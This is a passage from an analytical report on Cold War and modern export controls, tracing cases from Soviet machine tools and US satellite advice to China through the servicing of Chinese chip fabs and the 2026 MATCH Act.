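In early January 1980 the American government suspended all outstanding validated licences (authorisations for particular sales) for exports to the Soviet Union and stopped processing new applications. On 11 January it also refused eight applications to export high technology, as Carter reported to Congress. These measures also blocked any spare parts and services that needed a validated licence.

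In April the Commerce Department resumed work under a "no exceptions" policy. The United States would refuse most exports of items on the CoCom lists and would no longer ask the committee for exceptions. The other members agreed to do the same. The new rules still allowed some humanitarian exports and the servicing needed for safeguards, presumably because a supplier who stops servicing a computer can no longer check how its owner uses it.

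The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an update of the earlier study, describes the review of the suspended licences. Firms returned more than 1,000 licences. The department cancelled over 500 without reviewing them, because they had expired or the goods had already shipped. Of the rest, it reinstated 281, revoked 120, cancelled another 54 and stopped processing 21. The suspension thus permanently stopped only a minority of the sales. The new policy was much stricter about future sales, and in the 18 months to September 1981 the government refused every application to sell high technology to the Soviet Union.

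The controls did not cover Eastern Europe, whose armies had not joined the invasion. The United States approved $127 million of high-technology exports to the region in 1979 and $340 million in 1980. Nobody has shown that these goods went on to the Soviet Union, but East European agencies were already passing Western technology to it, so the government left a possible route open.

### The Kama River truck plant

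The Kama River plant, east of Moscow, was the largest truck factory in the world. American companies supplied about a third of its equipment, including an IBM computer that controlled the foundry, according to a consultancy report quoted by Multinational Monitor (1982). In the late 1970s the American government learned that the Soviet army was using Kama trucks and that Kama engines were going into military vehicles, and Soviet troops then rode the trucks into Afghanistan.

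The Secretary of Commerce held that the Soviet Union had broken no conditions, because the licences did not restrict who could use the trucks. The computer licence restricted only the machine's capability. The US government could still refuse further supplies. After the invasion of Afghanistan, it imposed controls on parts for engine assembly lines at Kama and blocked an $8 million line from the American manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand.

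The Reagan administration told Congress that this had greatly delayed the expansion of engine production and had probably cost the Soviet Union a substantial number of trucks. Ingersoll-Rand's executives testified that the Soviet Union had ordered a replacement from Comau, a division of the Italian company Fiat. Both accounts may be true, since a new supplier needs time to deliver. But the administration had an interest in claiming success, and it gave no figure for the trucks lost. Its claim also concerned added production rather than existing output, since the public dispute was about an engine line that had never arrived. A shortage of American parts might have hurt the foundry more, because the IBM computer was already controlling it.

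Ingersoll-Rand gave up deals worth $60 million to sell automotive equipment to the Soviet Union and East Germany because insurers would no longer cover such sales against political risk.

### Technology already in allied hands

The government went further after the Polish authorities declared martial law in December 1981. It stopped licensing exports to the Soviet Union for nearly 11 months, and tried to control American technology that firms in Western Europe already had. Several of these firms were using rotors and blades from General Electric to build turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline. In June 1982 President Reagan forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, even under contracts that his government had already licensed.

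The French government ordered its companies to honour their contracts, and in August the subsidiary Dresser France shipped three compressors. The United States cut off Dresser France and other European firms from American goods and technology, then lifted all the sanctions in November. The know-how was in friendly countries whose governments could have enforced the ban but considered it illegal and wanted the pipeline.

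The stricter technology controls lasted much longer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush's Plate*, they were still in force when the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and West European governments were pressing for their removal.

### The Bryant grinders and missile accuracy

The two most notorious machine-tool sales of the period caused alarm because they seemed to give the Soviet Union threshold capabilities. For example, a missile accurate enough to destroy its target stays accurate enough until someone hardens or moves the target.

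In 1972 the Commerce Department licensed the export of sophisticated equipment for making ball bearings to several places in the Soviet Union, according to GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries*. The Bryant Chucking Grinder Company sold the grinding machines. Small, very regular bearings are useful in gyroscopes, which a missile's guidance system uses to track which way the missile is pointing. An uneven bearing makes the gyroscope drift, which sends the missile off course.

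Critics made a much larger claim. According to a passage quoted on the military blog WeaponsMan, the United States refused to sell this technology in the early 1960s, and the 1972 sale enabled the Soviet Union to make its missiles more accurate and to give each one several independently aimed warheads.

The government had approved the sale, so there was no offence to punish, but policy did change. The Bucy report called for controls on "keystone" equipment, and the Export Administration Act of 1979 required a list of militarily critical technologies that would include such equipment. By then the Soviet Union had had years to install and use the grinders.

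The timing casts doubt on the claim about warheads. The Soviet Union was testing missiles with multiple independently aimed warheads by 1973. Designing their guidance must have taken years, so the grinders can hardly have made the first of these missiles possible. They may later have helped factories mass-produce good bearings. Bearings are also only one source of error in a missile. Others are the accelerometers, the guidance computer and the warhead's flight through the atmosphere.

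Little firm evidence supports a more exact answer. When the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, studied old licensing cases, some people who knew about them were unavailable and others remembered them imperfectly. The Defense Department and the CIA declined to comment on the accuracy of its case studies. The grinders may well have contributed to later missiles, but nobody has established how much.

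### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines and submarine noise

In the early 1980s, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB bought advanced milling machines that could cut smoother propellers from bronze or stainless steel, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Uneven propeller blades can make a submarine easier to detect because they disturb the water and form bubbles, which make noise when they collapse.

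The machines came from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, and the computer controls from Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* puts the 1983–84 deal at $17 million. The export papers described a much simpler machine, and the Soviet buyers insisted on Norwegian controls, Tech Monitor reported. An investigation commissioned by Toshiba Machine's parent company later found that people involved had disguised machines and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*. The Pentagon claimed that the sale had helped Soviet submarines escape detection.

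Unlike the Bryant sale, this one broke the law, and Japan and the United States penalized the sellers. In 1987 Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The following year Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and excluded their parent companies from federal contracts for the same period. These penalties gave other firms a reason to obey the rules, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

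Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was much quieter than its predecessors. Some people in naval circles reportedly called these boats "Walker submarines" after the American naval spy John Walker, according to The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine*. Walker's ring operated for 18 years and had access to reports on how well American submarines' tactics worked against Soviet vessels. The US Navy's senior officer said the ring could have done the most damage in anti-submarine warfare, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. The link between Walker and the Victor III's design is a plausible assumption. Such reports could have shown Soviet commanders that their submarines were too easy to hear, but not how to machine quieter propellers, so espionage and machine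 tools may both have contributed to making the submarines quieter.

Toshiba offered another explanation, that the Soviet Union already had French machines for the same work. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of the machinery went to military plants, where the police said it helped to make nuclear arms and propellers for hard-to-detect submarines.

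The police findings make it more likely that Western machine tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter, but less likely that Toshiba's machines were solely responsible. They also suggest that recovering Toshiba's machines alone would have achieved little. By 1987 the Soviet navy could already have fitted the propellers, and it could have kept using them even if the milling machines had broken down for lack of parts. The United States could still try to regain part of its advantage by improving its sonar to detect the quieter submarines.

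## Communications satellites: controls reimposed in 1999

Unlike the Soviet Union, which acquired Western machines, China mostly got advice from American satellite makers in the 1990s about why its rockets kept failing. The United States relaxed its controls on commercial satellites in 1996, and Congress restored them from March 1999, after the advice had become a scandal. By then Chinese engineers had already used the advice. American firms later blamed the restored controls for driving customers to Europe.

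### Why American satellites flew on Chinese rockets

In the 1980s the US government planned to launch nearly all satellites, including commercial ones, on the space shuttle, so manufacturers cut back production of other rockets. The loss of the shuttle Challenger ended that plan and left too few rockets. An American launch came to cost two to four times as much as a Russian or Chinese one, according to Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence specialist on Soviet and Chinese missiles. He wrote the missile chapter of Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues' *The Cox Committee Report* (1999), a Stanford University critique.

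In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let China launch American-built satellites, provided that the United States kept control of them at the launch site. The State Department licensed these exports because satellites were on its munitions list, which covers military goods. In October 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The State Department continued to license encryption, guidance and upper-stage engines.

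The Commerce Department had licensed some satellites even earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, three built by the American company Hughes were launched in 1995 and 1996 without a Defense Department monitor, because monitoring depended on a State Department licence.

### What the engineers told China

Hughes lost satellites on China's Long March rockets in December 1992 and January 1995. Its engineers blamed the fairing, the cover that protects a satellite while the rocket climbs through the atmosphere. The Chinese denied that their rocket was at fault. After the first loss they added rivets to the fairing rather than strengthening it the way Hughes had suggested.

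After the second loss, according to the Defense Department, Hughes showed Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they modelled the force of the air on the fairing, and helped them improve their calculations of the stresses on the rocket in flight. A single Commerce Department licensing officer had cleared the company's report without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

The scandal arose from a launch failure on 15 February 1996. A Long March 3B, on its first commercial flight, tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a satellite built by another American company, Loral. The official death toll was six, but other accounts put it at about 100. Chinese investigators blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the inertial measurement unit, the device that senses which way a rocket is pointing. Insurers would not cover the next launch until outsiders had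 reviewed this finding, so China asked a Loral vice president to chair a review committee. Its members included engineers from Loral, Hughes and a German company, and several retired experts.

The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing that April and May. They objected that a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the data the rocket had sent back. The cause might instead be a fault in another part of the unit, called the follow-up frame, or a break in the feedback circuit, and they recommended tests for all three possibilities. They also advised stricter quality control, tougher component testing, and backups for critical parts. Loral faxed their report to China in May without a licence. About ten days later the Chinese began testing the follow-up frame, which they had ruled out. They eventually traced the failure to bad connections in its amplifier.

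Loral did this five months before the Clinton administration moved satellites to the Commerce Department. Its State Department licences did not allow it to take part in a failure investigation. The 1996 relaxation therefore cannot explain what Loral did, although the 1995 Hughes report shows how little the Commerce Department scrutinised such advice.

### What the Cox Committee concluded

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate the satellite launches. Its declassified report of May 1999 attracted most attention for claiming that China had stolen American nuclear weapon designs. The committee also concluded that Hughes and Loral had passed on missile design information without the required licences, and that this had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would help China design future missiles. *Satellite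 Launches in the PRC*, the report's chapter on Hughes, found that the lessons about fairings applied directly to rockets that carry Chinese military satellites. The committee also judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B's guidance system for a new mobile intercontinental missile.

The committee had some grounds for concern, because China's space rockets and missiles are closely related. Most Long March models use a version of the CSS-4 intercontinental missile as their booster. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and ballistic missiles, and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only one, the warhead, was unique to missiles.

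Franklin thought the committee had claimed far more than it could support. A mobile missile accelerates harder than a space rocket and gets shaken on the road, so he thought China was unlikely to use the same guidance unit in both. A team from several government agencies had reached a similar view in 1998. China also would not need the bulbous fairing of a large satellite for a missile warhead. Franklin expected that some Chinese engineers would have noticed the unexplained data without American help. The Defense Department thought the review had very likely led China to the true fault, but Franklin agreed with the 1998 team, which said only that China may have found it sooner.

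The critics and the committee were closer on what China could learn from the method of investigation. The 1998 team worried most about China's exposure to Western ways of diagnosing a failure, which engineers could apply to any rocket or missile. Franklin also thought the example of rigorous fault analysis might help the Chinese design missiles. This is know-how in the Bucy report's sense, and it is almost impossible to measure. A Chinese reply, reproduced in FAS's *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), accused the committee of making a fuss about the failures. "Stole" is the wrong word for the Loral advice, since American engineers volunteered it.

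### The law of 1998 and the penalties

In September 1998, before the committee had finished its work, members of Congress added a section on satellites to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999 without holding hearings on it. The act returned commercial satellites and related items to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. Exporters now needed a technology protection plan approved by the Defense Department and had to pay for the department's monitors. They also needed a licence before joining any investigation of a failed launch.

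That last requirement directly addressed what had gone wrong in 1996, but the restored controls covered much more. Most of the new provisions referred to China, and the act exempted launches in allied countries from some of them. But the State Department also required licences for exports to close allies such as France and Canada. The defence industry analyst Pierre Chao pointed out in *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (2009) that once a satellite was legally a munition, so was every part, down to a simple bolt. Universities had to register as munitions contractors before they could discuss a scientific satellite with foreign partners, and Stanford withdrew from one international project rather than register.

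The companies settled civil charges with the State Department. In 2000 Lockheed Martin agreed to penalties of $13 million for sharing its assessment of a Chinese satellite motor. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that helping a launch company could aid missile development. The firms had spent, or promised to spend, about $23 million of the $65 million total on their own compliance. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes without prosecuting either.

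### What the United States got back

Loral briefly tried to recall the report. On 15 May 1996, after American officials objected, its managers understood that they should retrieve every copy. The vice president who had chaired the review asked its foreign members for their copies, but did not ask China's state launch company for the one he had sent it. A request would probably have made little difference, because the Chinese had had the report for days and began their tests about 20 May. Loral also shipped the wreckage of its satellite home, where its engineers found that the encryption devices were missing.

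China's rockets became much more reliable. After the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. The whole run is unlikely to have been luck. If each launch had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of 27 successes in a row would be 0.9^27, or about 6 percent. At 95 percent it would be about 25 percent.

The run does not show how much the American advice contributed. It includes many Long March models, but only the 3A, 3B and 3C used the guidance system that the reviewers discussed. The Long March 2E, whose fairing Hughes had criticised, last flew in 1995, before the run began.

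In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions for the Long March 3B, which covered everything the reviewers had recommended. The list was much longer than the one it had issued a year earlier, before the review. Loral denied that any of the improvements resulted from its participation. Franklin saw mainly closer attention to design, testing and quality control, which he would have expected after a string of failures. The timing of the tests makes Loral's denial hard to accept. The review probably helped China find this particular fault sooner, and may have prevented the loss of another rocket, but insurers were already pressing for better work.

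The successes began more than two years before the restored controls took effect and continued afterwards. The law could prevent further unlicensed advice and help deprive China of launch business, but it could not make Chinese rockets less reliable. China had no commercial launches between 2000 and October 2003, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account. The law was one reason, and another was that the United States banned satellite exports to China from September 2001 as a penalty for spreading missile technology.

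### How much business American firms lost

By every measurement, the American share of satellite manufacturing fell after 1999, but estimates of the drop vary widely. The Space Review put the average American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before the change. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, told Congress that the American share of the commercial satellite market had dropped from 73 to 27 percent, according to Satellite Today's *AIA Pushes For Easing Export Controls On Satellites* (2009).

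The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) found a much smaller decline. It reported that the American share of manufacturing had fallen since 1999 by 20 percent for all commercial communications satellites and by 10 percent for those in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day. The association's 73 percent would have dropped to 58 percent if the 20 percent fall means a fifth, or to 53 percent if it means 20 percentage points, and both are far above 27 percent.

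Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of years and of what to count. A large communications satellite costs $200 million to $500 million, and five companies built most of them, so a few orders can change market shares a lot. In a year with 20 orders, each satellite accounts for five percentage points of market share.

For the Air Force study, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked 274 space businesses what the controls had cost them, and 202 replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of the munitions rules. That is nearly $590 million a year, about the price of one to three large satellites, though the figure also includes other products. The State Department had refused fewer than 1 percent of licence applications. Firms mainly blamed delay, since agreements to share technical information took more than three months on average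 to approve.

The firms made these estimates themselves, and they wanted looser rules. The Bureau that ran the survey belongs to the department that had lost control of satellite licensing. The decline had other causes. Demand for satellites collapsed with the telecommunications bust around 2000, and many foreign buyers preferred suppliers from their own countries. Export sales brought in less than 10 percent of the industry's revenue, and most of the companies were financially sound.

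The best evidence that the controls themselves drove business away is that foreign competitors advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules for the munitions list. A buyer of such a satellite did not need American permission to launch or resell it. Some American companies said the European Space Agency had told European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States. The agency also paid for the development of competing parts, partly to avoid the American rules.

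Export controls can cause losses that outlast the controls themselves. A European manufacturer that can no longer easily buy an American component has to pay engineers to design and test a replacement, which it can keep using even if the American part becomes easy to buy again. Critics of chip controls later made the same argument about the chip designer Nvidia's sales in China. Chao, who had co-chaired a study of the space industry, told Congress in 2009 that the satellite controls might have encouraged countries that had been content with American components to develop their own space technology. He acknowledged that the controls may also have slowed these countries or raised their costs. Small American suppliers suffered most, because they had fewer staff to handle licences and depended more on a broad range of customers.

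### The relaxation of 2013 and 2014

In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported to Congress on the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 then allowed the President to remove commercial satellites from the list. New rules in 2014 returned control over exports of most communications satellites and their parts to the Commerce Department, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

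The American market share since then is a poor guide to whether lost customers returned. Operators ordered far fewer large geosynchronous satellites later in the decade, and the American company SpaceX began building thousands of small satellites for its own Starlink network, which increased American production without winning back foreign buyers. The new rules made American parts easier to buy, but a European manufacturer that had already developed its own had little reason to switch back. An operator that wanted the option of a Chinese launch still had to avoid American parts.

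## Chip factories in China after suppliers were told to leave

A chip factory, or fab, needs its suppliers for as long as it runs, unlike the Chinese rocket engineers, who needed their American reviewers only once. A government can therefore affect machines it cannot take back by ordering the suppliers to leave. The United States has done this to three Chinese firms since 2018. Production stalled at Fujian Jinhua, which was about to start making memory chips. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) lost time but then kept expanding. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, used Dutch machines it already owned to make more advanced chips than before. Dutch and Japanese companies still service such machines, and by early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law meant to stop them.

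### What a fab needs after the machines arrive

A chipmaker builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that it later cuts into chips. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away and measure the result. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* explains that even small offsets between layers can ruin a chip, so engineers measure the offset after an exposure and use the result to correct later exposures.

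Someone therefore has to install each machine, tune it to the factory's process and keep it tuned. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to maintain and calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Some parts wear out, including a lithography machine's laser, which an engineer has to replace. The laser usually comes from a specialist, either ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan. The suppliers also provide software updates.

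### Fujian Jinhua

The Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, on the Entity List in October 2018. The company had built a factory for DRAM, the working memory of computers, and was getting its production process from a Taiwanese partner, UMC. Within days, US prosecutors charged both companies with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. Engineers from the American toolmakers left the site, UMC suspended its work, and production had stalled by early 2019.

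Jinhua was especially vulnerable when the order came because its staff had not yet run the machines in volume and it had no sales to pay for a long delay. A memory maker that starts three years late has only an outdated chip to sell, whereas the uranium from Lanzhou was just as useful when it arrived more than three years after the Soviet experts left.

UMC pleaded guilty in 2020. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024, five years after the listing had halted its production.

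### YMTC and the rule on American engineers

The controls of 7 October 2022 dealt directly with know-how carried by people. An older rule required "US persons", meaning American firms and individuals, to get a licence before supporting work on weapons of mass destruction abroad, even if no American goods were involved. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this rule to anyone supporting the production of advanced chips in China, on the novel ground that such support "could involve" weapons of mass destruction. The new rule covered processors of the 16-nanometre generation or finer, DRAM of 18 nanometres or finer, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. It also applied to American citizens and green-card holders working for foreign companies.

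YMTC made flash memory, which stores data without power, and its chips had enough layers to fall under the rule. American toolmakers withdrew their staff that October, and the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List in December. The company had to interrupt its expansion, then resumed it with more Chinese tools. In the spring of 2025 the consultant Paul Triolo wrote in The Wire China that YMTC was still advancing its technology. How much output it lost in the meantime is uncertain.

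YMTC could cope more easily with losing its American suppliers because it makes flash memory. Flash makers fit more data on a chip mainly by stacking more layers, which depends heavily on deposition and etching. ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools for these two steps to be at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though they may process fewer wafers an hour. YMTC also kept buying from its Dutch and Japanese suppliers. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), YMTC and the Chinese DRAM maker CXMT have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

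### SMIC's 7-nanometre chips

SMIC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, such as the telecommunications company Huawei. The most advanced foundries print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. China makes its best chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. "Immersion" models sharpen the image by placing water between the lens and the wafer.

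The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reports that SMIC was nevertheless selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. (The number is the name of a technology generation, not the size of any part of the chip.) In 2023 SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone on DUV machines it had bought years earlier, according to *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools* (Tom's Hardware).

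SMIC did this by multi-patterning, which splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and an older machine has to expose about a dozen critical layers two, three or four times instead of once. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds another risk of misplacing a line.

An invented example shows how the errors add up. A fab that prints 12 layers three times each adds 24 exposures. If each extra exposure spoils 2 percent of the chips, 0.98^24, or 62 percent, of the otherwise good chips survive. This lowers the yield (the share of chips that work) from 80 percent to 49 percent.

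Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40 percent, against the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. At that yield, SMIC would have to process twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips. SMIC has since moved to a 5-nanometre process, for which Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20 percent and costs 40 to 50 percent above those of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry. All these figures are estimates from outside the company. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers have reached the limit of their machines and "are not able to shrink any more".

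Low yields matter less to a company with many machines, and Chinese firms bought many while they could. The Netherlands began to restrict exports of its best DUV machines in 2023 and widened the controls in September 2024, almost two years after the American rules. Chinese customers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. According to an estimate reported by Hindustan Times, China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

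Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, which could process several million 7-nanometre wafers. That would be enough for far more AI chips than Huawei sells, but the estimate is close to a theoretical ceiling. At 2.4 million exposures a year each, 90 machines could make 216 million. If each wafer needed about 100 exposures, all on these machines, they could process only about two million wafers a year, even if they never stopped. A fab can raise that figure by printing the easier layers on older tools, but machines do stop, and no fab uses all its immersion machines for its most difficult product.

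### What separated the three firms

| | Fujian Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put on the Entity List | October 2018 | December 2022 | December 2020 |
| Condition at the time | New factory, not yet in volume production | Established producer, expanding | Established producer with a large stock of machines |
| Who left | American toolmakers' staff; Taiwanese partner | American toolmakers' staff | American toolmakers' staff |
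| Who stayed | No partner able to complete the process | Dutch and Japanese suppliers | Dutch and Japanese suppliers |
| Result | Production stalled | Expansion interrupted, then resumed | 7-nanometre chips at low yields |

Jinhua was the only one of the three that depended on a departing partner for its whole process. It was also the least experienced, so one can't tell from its collapse which weakness mattered more. YMTC and SMIC already had engineers who knew their own processes, and could keep making chips while they looked for substitutes.

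SMIC's success is weak evidence that a fab can manage without foreign suppliers, because the suppliers of its most critical machines never left. American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do so. The CSIS study found that allied countries generally have no equivalent of the U.S. persons rule, so American officials asked their allies for help.

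### The quarrel over servicing

In April 2024 the Biden administration sent Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, to the Netherlands. Fortune (2024) reported that it wanted the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold before the Dutch controls took effect. ASML's chief executive said at the time that the company could service all the systems it had sold, though it could not use American parts in a limited number of them (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). Later that year Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC might lose its 7-nanometre production in the coming year.

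ASML's engineers still work in Chinese fabs. According to Tom's Hardware, the company is allowed to do basic maintenance there, but not upgrades that would improve a machine's performance beyond narrow limits.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in the Biden administration, argued the American case to Congress. He said that parts and servicing from allied countries help China maintain its advanced tools and shift business away from American firms, which are not allowed to provide them (McGuire 2025).

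The Dutch and Japanese governments have reasons beyond their companies' income to oppose a servicing ban. Triolo reports that both see having their own engineers in China as a way to keep control of the machines. If the engineers leave, Chinese competitors could get unrestricted access to the tools and reverse-engineer parts of them, and the companies would lose sight of what their customers are doing. Beijing has told both governments that it would retaliate severely against a ban. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes decrees Beijing adopted that year, which threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. Under a servicing ban, ASML could be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law.

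### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would prohibit sales of the most essential chipmaking tools to any buyer in China, including at least immersion DUV machines and tools that etch deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. The bill also names five companies, CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC, and would restrict exports, servicing and technical support to all their fabs, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office.

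The bill would first give diplomats time to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Senate version that allows 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. If the diplomats failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions itself, using the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. ASML's machines use light sources from Cymer in California, so Washington has strong practical leverage over them.

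Congress has considered stricter and looser wording on servicing. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) asked allies to require licences for servicing at the listed fabs and to refuse them as a matter of policy. An amendment drafted in June for the US House of Representatives (2026) kept a presumption of denial for exports but asked only for a licence requirement for servicing, so officials could keep approving repairs. The Senate version again had a policy of denial.

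The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, calling the claim to authority over Dutch exports unacceptable. Its foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that the government aimed to stop the bill from passing. ChinaTalk compares the dispute to the 1982 one over the Soviet gas pipeline, when European governments told their companies to ignore an American ban. It adds that this time the United States has negotiated for years, and that the two allies have already tacitly accepted American authority in smuggling cases.

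Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the allies' first deadline would fall in late May 2027, and the extended one in late August. Chinese fabs could use the months before these deadlines to buy machines and parts, as they did between 2022 and 2024.

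### How long the machines would run without ASML

The published estimates of what a servicing ban would do are brief and poorly supported. ChinaTalk cites unnamed experts who think all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. IO+ estimates that yields would start to fall after 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Fedasiuk and Torres give no forecast, but say that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. None of these sources shows a calculation of lost output.

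The number of machines still running depends on how many failures Chinese technicians could repair. If, for illustration, 5 percent of the working machines failed for good each month, 54 percent would still be running after a year and 29 percent after two. If local repairs cut the losses to 1 percent a month, those figures would be 89 and 79 percent. Owners could also strip some machines for parts to keep others going, which would slow the decline further.

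ChinaTalk gives good reasons to expect the slower decline. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers locally, often through subcontractors, so the people who fix the machines would still be in China and could be hired at a higher salary. The specialists who come from the Netherlands for certain jobs would be harder to replace. Spare parts are probably a bigger problem than staff. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply lasers, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common in the industry. But China has no ready substitute for the lithography machine, and according to ChinaTalk, losing ASML's machines could end advanced chipmaking there for some years.

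The effect of a ban on new sales has been estimated more carefully. According to HeadTopics' *ASML und China*, a summary of a Bernstein analysis, China will need about 220 immersion machines in 2027 and 2028 and 320 in 2029 and 2030 to expand as planned. ASML could build about 140 before a ban took effect. Together with machines that Chinese fabs are not fully using, these would give the fabs 150 to 200, enough to keep expanding until the end of 2028. A sales ban would therefore take about two years to affect growth and would not reduce existing output, whereas a servicing ban could, perhaps sooner.

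The cost to ASML is also in dispute. According to IO+, the company's finance chief said a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. ASML's service revenue in China is usually estimated at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or about 3 to 4 percent of its total revenue, so the finance chief's figure probably includes lost sales.

### Engineers for hire and the EUV prototype

China has also recruited people who know how the machines work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team had reverse-engineered ASML's technology and used parts from older ASML machines. Recruiters had offered specialists signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars, and some recruits worked under false names. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The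 government's target for producing working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The rule on American persons could do little about this because it binds only Americans. A Chinese engineer who has left a Dutch company can work for a Chinese one, subject to any contract or secrecy law the former employer can enforce. Hiring such an engineer also gives the Chinese company tacit knowledge that it can't get from the machine alone.

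In June 2026, according to Silicon Canals, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that an EUV machine or parts for one might also have reached China. ASML replied that it had never shipped either to China.

By October 2026, no public evidence showed that the prototype could make chips. That month Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but did not say when they would be ready, according to the Russian report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) treated Chinese claims of a breakthrough with caution.

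The start-up Langdao Silex has shown an EUV light source of just over 15 watts and expects to bring its technology to market in three to five years. Early versions of one ASML model produced 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao Silex seems to measure the light where it is created, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it.

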